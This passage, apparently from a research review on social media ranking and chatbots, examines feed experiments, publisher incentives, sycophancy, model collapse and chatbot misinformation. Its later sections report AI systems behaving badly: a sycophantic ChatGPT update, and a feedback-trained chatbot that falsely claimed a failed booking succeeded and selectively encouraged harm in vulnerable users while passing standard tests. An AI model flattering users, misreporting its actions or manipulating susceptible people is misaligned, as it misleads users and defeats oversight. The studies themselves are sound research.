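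Feelings warmed by 2.11 degrees when people saw fewer of these posts and cooled by 2.48 degrees when they saw more. Piccardi and colleagues compare each effect to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. Both estimates are imprecise, with confidence intervals of 0.15 to 4.06 and 0.17 to 4.79. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), a larger experiment with 9,386 users, also found that alternative rankings had a statistically significant effect on polarisation.

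People who saw fewer polarising posts also reported about 5 points less anger and 4 points less sadness, on a 100-point scale, in short surveys shown in their feed. People who saw more of them reported increases of about the same size. The effects on emotion had disappeared by the final survey, a day after the experiment ended, so they were probably brief. The effect on feelings towards the other party was still present then, but nobody knows how much longer it lasted.

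This result shows that removing posts can change attitudes, whereas studies that switched algorithms off found no effect. One likely reason for the difference is the size of the change to the feed. Participants viewed an average of 158 posts a day, and a 91% cut in polarising posts removed about 15 a day, or nearly a tenth of the feed. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues removed little more than a hundredth. The extension also moved hostile posts down even when they came from accounts the user followed, while a chronological feed still contains those posts.

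Very short exposure seems to have little effect. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the four experiments described at the start, which tested slanted and balanced recommendations on a copy of YouTube's interface. The slanted recommendations had only limited effects on people's attitudes. But participants watched for an average of 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania. The experiments are good evidence that one evening of one-sided videos does not radicalise people, but they provide little evidence about the effects of watching such videos for a year.

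### Leaving Facebook and Instagram

Deactivation experiments remove the whole platform, including the accounts people follow. The largest, *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024), included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. A randomly chosen 27% received $150 to stay off their platform for the six weeks before the US election. The others received $25 to stay off for one week, so the experiment measures the effect of five more weeks off the platform.

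Leaving Facebook made people less informed about current events. Their ability to tell real news events from invented ones fell by 0.098 standard deviations, about a fifth of the gap between people with and without a college degree. Their ability to tell true statements from circulating misinformation may have improved, by 0.042 standard deviations. For example, they became less likely to believe that millions of people had cast fraudulent ballots. This second effect would have been significant if tested alone (P = 0.012), but it was not after adjusting for the number of outcomes tested, so it is only suggestive. An overall knowledge index that combined the two measures barely changed and so doesn't show either effect.

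Hostility towards the other party fell by 0.031 standard deviations on Facebook, again short of significance after the adjustment. Allcott and colleagues describe the effects on polarisation as close to zero, but they also cite an estimate that this hostility has grown by 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978. Their figure equals about a year and a half of that growth. Piccardi and colleagues used the same kind of comparison to present their effect as large, but the two results are closer than these descriptions suggest.

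Leaving either platform reduced political participation, mainly online activities such as posting about politics and signing petitions. It had no significant effect on voter turnout, and the confidence intervals rule out a change of more than about 1.6 percentage points. Leaving Facebook may also have reduced votes for Trump. The estimated effect is equivalent to 1.3% of Trump voters switching to Joe Biden, but it narrowly missed the threshold for statistical significance that the researchers had set in advance.

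An experiment before the 2018 midterm elections found that leaving Facebook reduced polarisation on political issues by 0.10 standard deviations. The 2020 experiment ruled out an effect of that size for its own period. Allcott and colleagues suggest that one platform matters less during a presidential campaign, when people get political messages from so many other sources. The two surveys also asked about different issues.

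Gauthier and colleagues argue that deactivation can have political effects where a chronological feed has none because deactivation cuts people off from the accounts they follow. That would fit the 2018 result. But deactivation also removes messages from friends and news from mainstream outlets, and people replace some of the lost time with other apps. People who left Facebook spent about 8 extra minutes a day on other social apps and 2 on Instagram. The experiments therefore compare the whole platform with its substitutes and don't isolate the effect of its algorithm.

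### Time online and false beliefs

*The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* (Li, Bond and colleagues, *PLOS ONE*, 2026) looked for effects of social media use on factual beliefs without changing anyone's feed. The researchers surveyed one panel of Americans five times around the 2020 election and a second panel seven times during the pandemic, from December 2020 to June 2021. For each survey, they picked true and false news stories that had recently drawn a lot of engagement on social media and asked participants to judge a central claim from each. Software on participants' phones and computers recorded their use of Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and Instagram.

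Each person received a score for telling true claims from false ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The average was about 0.75. The statistical model compared people with one another and each person's scores between periods of heavier and lighter use. Heavier use was not associated with a significant decline in scores for any of the four platforms. People who reported more use of YouTube or Twitter scored slightly better, but the recorded data did not confirm this, and Li and colleagues suspect that it reflects errors in what people remember.

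The recurring surveys and recorded use make this better than most observational evidence, but it measures only how long people spent online, so an hour of a friend's holiday photographs counts the same as an hour of conspiracy videos. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that their averages could hide an effect on the small minority who see most of the false content.

A more specific change to the feed did affect factual beliefs. In *The Elite Effect* (Jaidka, Lelkes and colleagues, 2026), a custom mobile app hid politicians' posts from the X timelines of one random group. For a second group, it also hid posts that mentioned politicians. Both groups saw less low-credibility material and reshared much less of it. They also became less susceptible to misinformation and more accurate about facts. The app hid prominent politicians whatever their record, so the experiment did not depend on fact-checkers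 to identify bad sources, as Meta's did. But this also meant hiding a great deal of legitimate political speech.

### Small effects and millions of views

An effect too small to notice in one person can still matter if enough people experience it. For a set of headlines,

total effect = Σᵢ (views of headline i) × (effect of one view of headline i)

In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated this sum for COVID-19 vaccine stories on Facebook. *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024), an MIT account of the work, describes their method. In randomised experiments, they showed thousands of people headlines from 130 vaccine stories and measured how each headline changed their intention to get vaccinated. The best predictor of a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested the vaccine was harmful to health.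 The researchers used that pattern, ratings from other participants and language software to predict the effect of 13,206 widely viewed links from the first three months of the vaccine rollout. They then combined each prediction with Facebook's data on how many users had seen the link.

Falsehoods that fact-checkers had flagged reduced vaccination intentions the most per view, but they received only about 8 million of 2.7 billion views (0.3%). Unflagged headlines that cast doubt on the vaccine reduced intentions 46 times as much in total. Because each view of them had a smaller effect, they must have received more than 46 times as many views, or over 370 million.

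A single headline accounted for 54.9 million of those views. A respected news outlet had reported that a doctor died two weeks after receiving the vaccine. The article explained that the cause of death was uncertain, but most people who scroll past a headline never open the article. A filter for untrustworthy sources, like the one in Meta's experiment, would have left this post in the feed. All the websites with low credibility ratings together had only 5.1% of the views.

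As many as 3 million more Americans might have been vaccinated if Facebook users had not seen the vaccine-sceptical content, according to an exploratory analysis. This estimate depends on several assumptions. The experiments measured intentions straight after people read a headline, and some of those people would have changed their minds again before an appointment. The 46 to 1 ratio is more reliable than the 3 million, because errors cancel out when they affect flagged and unflagged headlines equally.

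The figure of 3 million is still useful for judging null results. It equals about 1.3% of the 231 million adult American Facebook accounts in the data of Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues. If an experiment has 8,000 people in each of two groups and asks a yes-or-no question that splits them evenly, the margin of error on the difference is about 1.5 percentage points. The experiment would be more likely to miss an effect of 1.3 points than to detect it, so even an experiment this large can miss an effect that involves millions of people.

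### The findings by outcome

These studies seem to conflict largely because they measured different outcomes. Opinions on current events and feelings towards the other party have changed within weeks, while party loyalty and voter turnout have not. The evidence on factual belief is the most mixed, partly because the interventions differ so much in how many posts they remove.

| Outcome | Evidence of a change | No measurable change |
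|---|---|---|
| Factual belief | Hiding politicians' posts improved accuracy on X, as Jaidka and colleagues found. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, leaving Facebook reduced knowledge of the news and may have reduced false beliefs | Removing untrustworthy sources, in the experiment by Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues; spending more time on four platforms, in the panels of Li and colleagues |
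| Policy opinion | Switching on X's algorithm moved opinions to the right, as Gauthier and colleagues found. Following progressive-minded creators moved them to the left | Switching X's algorithm off; leaving Facebook or Instagram in 2020 |
| Hostility towards the other party | Showing people fewer or more polarising posts changed their feelings by about 2 points in 100, as Piccardi and colleagues found | Switching X's algorithm on or off; leaving Facebook or Instagram in 2020 |
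| Behaviour | X's algorithm led people to follow conservative activists. Leaving Facebook or Instagram reduced online political participation | Voter turnout after leaving Facebook or Instagram; likes and reposts after a change in polarising posts |

Vaccination intentions fall between belief and behaviour. The headline experiments found clear effects on them, but did not follow people to the clinic.

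Like other field experiments, these largely miss any change in what people post. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that debates about belief overlook such changes, even though people also learn from ranking which messages spread.

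## How ranking changes what people publish

Publishers can see which posts are shared most. If a story about a crime gets ten times as many shares as one about a city budget, an editor has a reason to commission more crime stories. Those stories also appear on the newspaper's website, in its newsletter and in chronological feeds. Ranking can therefore change what is available even to people who never use a ranked feed.

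Clementson describes engagement-based ranking as a "selection environment". Ranking rewards some messages, people who post learn which ones, and the supply of information gradually changes for everyone. On this view, a feed can have weak effects on its users' attitudes over a few weeks and still do serious harm over several years. The political scientist Kevin Munger made a similar argument in *Mark Zuckerberg Wants You To Think That His Algorithms are All-Powerful* in 2023, when Meta's election experiments came out. He argues that social media has its largest effect through the feedback audiences give producers, who are either addicted to that feedback or using it to maximise profit.

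### What experiments on users leave out

Suppose 5 of every 100 available posts are misleading before a platform introduces ranking, and the figure rises to 10 over several years as publishers adapt. The ranked feed also shows misleading posts at 1.2 times their share of the available posts, so its users see 12 per 100. Researchers then move a few thousand randomly chosen users to a chronological feed, which shows misleading posts in proportion to their share, so these users see 10 per 100. The researchers find that ranking adds 2 misleading posts per 100, but people with the ranked feed see 7 more per 100 than they did before ranking began.

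Let q₀ be the misleading share of available posts without ranking, q₁ the share after publishers have adapted, and a the factor by which the ranked feed multiplies that share. Then

total effect = aq₁ − q₀ = (a − 1)q₁ + (q₁ − q₀)

The experiment measures only the first term, which is 0.2 × 10 = 2. The second term, the change in supply, is 10 − 5 = 5. It cancels out of the comparison because both groups draw on the same pool of posts. Recruiting more users would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be about 2, while the total effect is 7.

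Suppose each extra misleading post per 100 leads 0.1% of users to believe something false. The experiment would have to detect a difference of 0.2 percentage points, far less than the margin of error of about 1.5 points for two groups of 8,000. The total effect would be 0.7 points, or 700,000 people on a platform with 100 million users.

An experiment can even get the direction of the effect wrong. In the 2020 Facebook experiment, the untrustworthy share was 41% lower with ranking, so a was about 0.59. With the same invented supply figures, people would see 5.9 misleading posts per 100 in the ranked feed and 10 in the chronological feed. Ranking would appear to remove 4.1 misleading posts per 100, but people would see 0.9 more than they did before ranking existed. Ranking could also have reduced the supply, because demoting untrustworthy sources gives publishers a reason not to become untrustworthy.

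### What would count against the argument

People could use the supply-side argument to dismiss any null result, so it needs its own tests. It holds only if ranking rewards misleading posts more than another system would, publishers respond to that reward, and the supply of posts changes enough to do harm.

Theory gives some support to the first claim. In *Ranking for engagement*, Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio model a feedback loop between users' behaviour and a post's visibility, and find that giving more weight to likes or reshares amplifies misinformation. But the Facebook result suggests the opposite for one platform in one period.

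To test the second claim, a platform could randomise publishers instead of readers. It could give half of them extra exposure for accurate posts and compare what the two halves publish a year later. It could also change the ranking for an entire country or language community with its own publishers. If publishers kept posting the same mixture after a large and lasting change in which posts the feed promoted, the argument would fail. The argument would also be doubtful if the same publishers changed just as much on platforms that had not changed their ranking, because that would suggest another cause, such as an election.

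Audiences may also reward poor material even without ranking. NYU Stern describes research on several platforms, including some without engagement-based ranking. On all of them, a given user's lower-quality news posts drew more engagement on average. Allen, a co-author, concludes that these are "human tendencies, not just technical ones". If so, publishers could learn from likes on a chronological feed that lower-quality material draws more engagement, and ranking would matter only to the extent that it increases the reward.

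### Learning to express outrage

The best evidence that ordinary users respond to such rewards comes from research on moral outrage, which combines anger or disgust at a perceived wrong with blame or a wish to punish. *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021) used software trained to recognise outrage to analyse 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. When the likes and shares for a person's outraged tweets doubled, that person expressed 2% to 3% more outrage the next day they tweeted. The estimate accounts for the person's followers, how often they tweeted and the feedback on their other tweets.

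The effect was smaller for people who had used Twitter longer, perhaps because they had already learned what their followers reward. It was also smaller in politically extreme networks, where people expressed more outrage to begin with.

Because these records cannot establish cause, Brady and colleagues also ran two experiments with 120 people each. Participants scrolled through a simulated feed, then chose 30 times between posting an outraged political tweet and a neutral one, and received likes for each choice. When outrage earned more likes, they increasingly chose it. In the second experiment, neutral tweets earned more likes for one group, and that group moved towards neutral tweets. The same kind of learning could make a platform calmer if calm posts earned more likes. However, participants had an incentive to collect likes, so the experiments show that people can learn what an audience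 rewards, but are weaker evidence of how hard people try to please an audience in ordinary life.

People also copied what they saw. On the first choice, before anyone had received a like, participants whose feeds had contained mostly outraged tweets favoured the outraged tweet by odds of about five to one. A change in what some people post can thus spread to others whose own posts get no likes.

Outrage can be accurate and justified, so more of it does not necessarily mean more misinformation. *From likes to trusts* (Ceylan and Wood, 2026) reviews evidence that users learn to share attention-grabbing posts in much the same way, even when the posts are inaccurate, and that this can become a habit. None of this evidence isolates the effect of ranking, because people also learn from likes in a chronological feed. But a ranker that shows outraged posts to more people gives those posts more chances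 to collect likes, which further encourages users to post outrage.

### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

In January 2018 Facebook reorganised its feed around what it called "meaningful social interactions". Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the aim was to strengthen bonds between friends and family. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reported from internal documents that the company was also worried about a decline in comments and original posts. To measure success, Facebook counted a like as 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text as 5, and a significant comment as 30, so an argument with ten such comments was worth as much as 300 likes.

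That autumn Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the most divisive content was going viral. One BuzzFeed post, about things that "almost all white people are guilty of saying", had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Videos about news and articles about animals did poorly. Peretti wrote that staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". BuzzFeed had lost traffic after the change and had an interest in reversing it, but Facebook's own researchers also found that publishers and political parties were shifting their posts towards outrage and sensationalism.

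The most specific evidence comes from an internal Facebook report from April 2019. The social media team of an unnamed Polish party estimated that its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative, and explicitly attributed the shift to the new algorithm. Parties in Spain had learned that harsh attacks on opponents drew the most engagement. Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India.

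These accounts are valuable because the people who wrote the posts explained why they had changed them. But a party that attacks its opponents also has a motive to blame Facebook. Independent data from Poland only partly support the complaint, according to a Washington Post report carried by Stars and Stripes (2021). Dominik Batorski, a founder of the analytics firm Sotrender, found that negative posts were more likely to get many shares after 2018. Yet the opposition party Civic Platform had already become more negative in 2015, when it lost elections, and the governing Law and Justice party became more positive on its main page after 2018. Batorski examined only official pages, and much of the parties' fighting took place elsewhere. The data are therefore consistent with a change in what Facebook rewarded, but they do not show that all parties responded to it.

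Ranking can also change what gets published by driving some publishers out of business. BuzzFeed's traffic fell 13% in the first half of 2018, and that of Topix, a site known for local forums, fell 53%. These before-and-after figures don't show whether Facebook's promotion of friends' posts caused the falls. Chiou and Tucker (2025), in *Algorithms and Online News*, compared news sites' visits from Facebook with their visits from Twitter and found no evidence that the promotion had reduced visits from Facebook. This comparison is better evidence about the cause because a fall in interest in news would probably have affected visits from both platforms.

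A separate Facebook change, which demoted posts that fish for engagement, did reduce visits to recently established news sites. Chiou and Tucker found some evidence that the more internet-savvy sites recovered faster. This would be expected if those sites had adapted, but visit counts do not show what they changed.

More recently, Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025) studied 5.2 million Facebook posts by 40 news organisations. In *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, they found that Facebook's changes made news less visible. Less exposure gives a newsroom less reason to invest in posts for the platform, but to show that the changes affected what newsrooms publish, researchers would also need evidence that they went on to publish less, or something different.

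### Language models trained for audience approval

A language model can adapt to an audience in a single round of training, much faster than a newsroom can. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write social media posts about news articles and campaign statements for political candidates. Each model wrote two versions of each post or statement. GPT-4o mini played twenty readers with different personal backgrounds, who chose between the versions and gave their reasons. The researchers then trained the model to write more like the version the majority preferred and to predict the readers' reasons.

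The table compares each trained model with its original version. GPT-4o judged which texts contained false or invented claims.

| Task and model | Share of contests won against the original | False claims before training | False claims after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media posts, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media posts, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Campaign statements, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
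| Campaign statements, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |

The paper's most striking figure, in the first row, is a 188.6% increase in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts. Each model wrote posts about 1,024 articles, so Qwen's false posts rose from about 17 to 49. Llama's fell from about 80 to 57, even though readers liked its posts more after training. Together, the two models' false posts rose from about 97 to 106, an increase of only 9%.

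Campaign statements became less accurate with both models, but the size of the effect depended on how El and Zou described the simulated readers. When they used age, income and similar traits instead of biographies, false claims rose by only 8% for Qwen and 2% for Llama.

Some of the errors were minor, such as a post that put a bombing's death toll at 80 when the article had reported at least 78. Human review matched GPT-4o on 18 of 20 social media posts, but that sample is too small to estimate GPT-4o's error rate well when the changes amount to a few percentage points. Real readers also know things that the article does not mention, and may respond badly to a fabrication. The researchers tested human preferences only for a third task, sales pitches, where people chose the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases (56%).

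The experiments are good evidence that training for approval can increase false claims even when models are instructed to stay truthful. If an invented detail makes a post more vivid and the readers prefer it, training reinforces the invention along with the rest of the post. The experiments provide only weak evidence about how often this would happen with other models or real audiences.

### Generated posts made for payment

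Platforms can reward creators with direct payments as well as exposure. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026), a theoretical paper on how the two work together, finds that when creators have information the platform lacks, fewer of them remain viable, and entire categories of content may disappear. Generative AI changes which creators are viable because it makes posts so cheap to produce.

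Suppose a platform pays $1 per 1,000 views. A video that costs $200 to film needs 200,000 views to break even, while an AI-generated one that costs 20 cents needs 200. For the same $200, a publisher can upload 1,000 generated videos and make a profit if one gets 250,000 views and the rest get none. The publisher does not have to know what the audience likes, because the ranking algorithm promotes whichever video does well.

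Selection for popularity can make a publisher's videos less accurate even if the publisher does not intend to deceive anyone. Suppose half of the videos contain false claims, and these are twice as likely as the others to become hits. Two thirds of the hits will then be false. If the publisher models the next batch on the hits, two thirds of that batch will be false, and so will four fifths of its hits.

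People made deceptive content for money long before they could generate it this easily. Most of the deceptive networks that Appel and colleagues studied had financial aims. Groups like the one in Kosovo had to find or copy each item, and generative AI removes much of that work.

The number of generated posts can be a poor guide to their influence. In the example, 999 of the 1,000 videos have no viewers, so counting uploads would greatly overstate their reach. Unwatched posts can still matter if they end up in later models' training data. Counting views would measure reach better, though some of those views would have gone to similar human-made videos anyway. To estimate what payments add to misinformation, researchers would need to know how many of the views went to videos making false claims, and how many of those videos their makers would have uploaded without the prospect of payment.

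## How chatbots reinforce beliefs and recycle errors

A chatbot answers one person at a time and can fit its reply to that person's views, whereas a publisher has to guess what a whole audience will like. About 10% of Americans use chatbots for news at least sometimes, according to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026). Feedback can arise at three points. Companies train models on people's approval, which can teach the models to agree with users. During a conversation, a user and a chatbot can reinforce each other's errors. Chatbot-written text also spreads across the web, where later models learn from it.

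### Training a model to please

A language model first learns to predict text, and its developer then trains it further to give good answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this second stage for ChatGPT. The model writes responses to a prompt, and the company scores them with a weighted mix of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

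The weights matter here as much as they do in a feed. Suppose the score is

R = q + w × a

where q is the quality of a response, a is the chance that the user gives it a thumbs-up, and w is the weight on approval. A candid reply has q = 0.8 and a = 0.5, while a flattering one has q = 0.6 and a = 0.9. If w is 0.3, the candid reply wins by 0.95 to 0.87. If w is 0.6, the flattering reply wins by 1.14 to 1.10, and training begins to favour flattery.

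An update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model, which reached all users on 25 April 2025, made it markedly sycophantic. The model agreed with people and flattered them when it should not have, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Its account does not separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight when it collects feedback.

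Tests before the release had looked good. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but user approval is poorly suited to detecting sycophancy, because a sycophantic model has been trained to give answers that users like. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy itself. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' reaction.

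In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from users simulated by language models. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users gave bad ratings when they heard about the error, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to question whether the trip was a good idea. In another setting, users described problems such as a temptation to take drugs, and the chatbot learned to encourage the behavior.

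The researchers then changed the second setting so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their background details and gave them that encouragement, while it gave everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often rated the manipulative models no worse than the originals. Real users would be harder to pick out, because the researchers had included hints in the vulnerable users' descriptions that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even so, the experiment shows that a model can behave well on average and still harm the people most open to manipulation. Using another language model to filter bad conversations out of the training data helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

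More recent evidence suggests that human approval rewards flattery less consistently than these cases imply. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) analysed three datasets in which people had chosen between chatbot responses, and scored how far each response agreed with the user. People preferred the more agreeable response more often than the less agreeable one, by a margin of 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. The margin was often largest where the user was right and deserved agreement.

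When a user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, the preference for agreeable responses depended on who did the rating. Visitors to the public site Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points, while annotators recruited across five countries for the Community Alignment dataset slightly favoured the less agreeable one. A company can therefore reduce the pressure towards flattery by changing whose ratings it collects.

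Personal information had a clearer effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues sent 14 models messages containing false, contested or unverifiable claims. Placing a profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. Many chatbots now store details about their users, so this effect can occur long after a model's training has ended.

Models do not seem to be getting steadily more sycophantic. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies and found no upward trend. In their experiment, people found a chatbot less useful and less enjoyable when its instructions made it more sycophantic than usual. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's trial, in which users liked the sycophantic update. People may enjoy some validation but tire of too much, and a thumbs-up for one reply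 may not predict whether someone wants to use the chatbot again.

### Errors that grow in conversation

Even a model that isn't trained to please its users can magnify their mistakes. Glickman and Sharot tested this in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2025). Participants judged whether groups of 12 faces were on average happier or sadder. They answered "sadder" slightly too often, about 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on these answers classified about 65% of the groups as sadder. A model that always gives the most likely answer exaggerates even a slight tendency in the human answers it learned from.

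New participants then judged each group themselves, saw the classifier's judgement and could change their minds. Their initial judgements shifted too, from about 50% "sadder" before they saw any of the classifier's answers to about 56% while they worked with it. Bias did not grow like this when people saw other people's answers. An accurate classifier improved people's judgements, so people can pick up a model's accuracy as well as its bias. The faces were ambiguous and participants had no stake in the answers, which probably made them easier to sway than they would be on politics or health.

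Chatbots can also mislead through their selection of evidence. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked 557 people to work out a hidden rule behind sequences of numbers, with a chatbot supplying further examples. An ordinary chatbot made people less likely to find the rule and inflated their confidence about as much as one told to be sycophantic. Participants who instead saw random examples of the true rule discovered it about five times as often.

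A chatbot that mentions only supporting facts can mislead a user even if every statement is true. Suppose a user thinks a theory has a 50% chance of being true, and 20 facts bear on it. Ten support the theory and each multiply the odds that it is true by 1.5, while the other ten each divide the odds by 1.5. A user who hears all 20 stays at 50%. If the chatbot mentions only the ten supporting facts and the user takes them for a fair sample, the odds rise to 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, which is a probability of 98%.

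Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) used a similar model to study "delusional spiralling", in which long conversations leave someone convinced of an outlandish idea. They found that sycophantic chatbots cause spiralling even in ideal Bayesians, simulated users who update their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. Neither restricting the chatbot to true statements nor telling users that it might be sycophantic eliminated the problem.

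The simulation shows that spiralling can happen, but not how often. Most evidence about real people comes from individual cases, such as those in a *New York Times* article that prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on sycophancy. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, or about 560,000 of its 800 million users at the time. People who already have these conditions also use chatbots, so we can't tell from this estimate how many people became ill, or got worse, because of one.

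The best evidence on ordinary advice suggests that chatbots bring people's views closer together. Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. After saying which way they were leaning, some participants talked to a chatbot before deciding, and others decided without one. The chatbot was sycophantic by the researchers' measures, offering 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet it narrowed the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% expected the chatbot to drive people apart.

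Conlon and Schwardmann attribute this to people expecting some flattery and discounting it, while still learning from the facts and counterarguments in the reply. On questions with a correct answer, the chatbot made people more accurate. A more sycophantic version reduced disagreement between people less, but did not increase it. This is strong evidence that the usual level of sycophancy does not make most people's decisions more extreme. It is weaker evidence about someone who spends weeks discussing a single grand theory with a chatbot that remembers every conversation, and a severe effect on a few people might not show up in an average over 1,500.

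Chatbots can weaken even strongly held beliefs. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those specific reasons over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. A professional fact-checker rated 128 of the model's claims and judged none of them false.

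However, the researchers had told the model to argue against the theory. In *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies* (2026), Costello and a larger group studied 2,724 participants who were unsure about a conspiracy theory, and told GPT-4o to argue for the theory with some of them. The model raised belief about as much as it lowered belief when it argued against the theory. Telling it to use only accurate information made it much less able to promote conspiracies. The model can therefore persuade people in either direction, and much depends on what its developer or user has told it to do.

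### When models learn from generated text

Text from chatbots ends up in articles, posts and reference pages, and developers collect such pages to train new models. *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) studied what happens when each model learns only from the output of the one before. The models lose quality and variety, an effect called "model collapse".

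The main cause is sampling. Suppose 1% of all documents mention some obscure fact.

1. A developer trains a model on 100 documents. The chance that none of them mentions the fact is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. In that case the model never learns it.
2. If some documents do mention it, the model reproduces it at whatever rate it had in the sample, which might be 1% or 3%.
3. The next model trains on 100 documents from the first one, with the same risk of missing the fact. Once it has disappeared, no later model can recover it.

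If this continues for long enough, the fact vanishes in 99 cases out of 100 and spreads to every document in the remaining one. Real models add further errors because they cannot represent their training data perfectly. Shumailov and colleagues distinguish an early stage, in which rare material disappears, from a late stage, in which the output bears little resemblance to the original. When they retrained a small language model on its own versions of Wikipedia text, a passage about medieval architecture had become a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails by the ninth generation. The damage was much smaller when they kept 10% of the original data in each round.

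Developers do not normally throw away their old data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) compared replacing the data in each generation with adding the new text to everything collected before. For a simple linear model, they proved that the extra error grows in proportion to the number of generations n if new data replace the old. If the data accumulate, the error after n generations is at most

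e × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

where e is the error after one generation. The terms shrink because each new batch is a smaller part of the total. The sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

| Generations | Error if new data replace the old | Largest error if data accumulate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1e | 1e |
| 5 | 5e | 1.46e |
| 10 | 10e | 1.55e |
| 100 | 100e | 1.63e |

Experiments with small language models and image generators showed the same pattern, so collapse looks avoidable as long as developers keep human-written text. But the proof only limits the average error across everything a model learns. A model could still learn a particular falsehood, because a developer who keeps every old document also keeps the false ones that chatbots helped write.

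Human beliefs may narrow as well. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that models learn people's beliefs, repeat them to users, and then learn the reinforced beliefs from what those users write. For example, if 60 out of 100 people hold a view, a chatbot always presents that view, and a tenth of the remaining dissenters adopt it each round, 86 people hold it after ten rounds. They might take the growing agreement as further evidence, although nobody has learned anything new.

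Qiu and colleagues found that the variety of concepts in a large collection of real ChatGPT conversations dropped suddenly after OpenAI released new GPT versions, and stayed lower. This is weak evidence for the hypothesis, because a new version may attract different users, or the same users with different tasks, and the conversations don't record what people went on to believe. In their simulations, the whole cycle could lock a group into a false belief, but language models played the people.

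### How often chatbots repeat false news

Many chatbots now search the web while they answer, so a false page can influence a reply within hours, without any retraining. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources and tracks false claims, asked leading chatbots about false claims in the news in August 2024 and again a year later. The share of responses that repeated the claim rose from 18% to 35%, and refusals fell from 31% to zero, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*. The share that did neither rose from 51% to 65%. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) attributes the rise in false answers both to web access and to updates that made chatbots more willing to respond.

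Results from 2026 are somewhat better. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) used 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran. For each, NPR and NewsGuard wrote a neutral question and a leading one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. They put all 30 questions to six popular chatbots in July. A response counted as a success only if it challenged the claim at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. The chatbots succeeded about three-quarters of the time.

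How often chatbots repeat false claims can depend on the language of the question. In *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, NewsGuard's Lin and Blachez (2026) tested 11 chatbots on ten pro-China falsehoods. In response to neutral and leading questions, the chatbots repeated false information 24% of the time in English and 33% in Mandarin. For example, the French company Mistral's chatbot found no credible evidence when asked in English whether millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president, but it said yes in Mandarin and cited Chinese state media.

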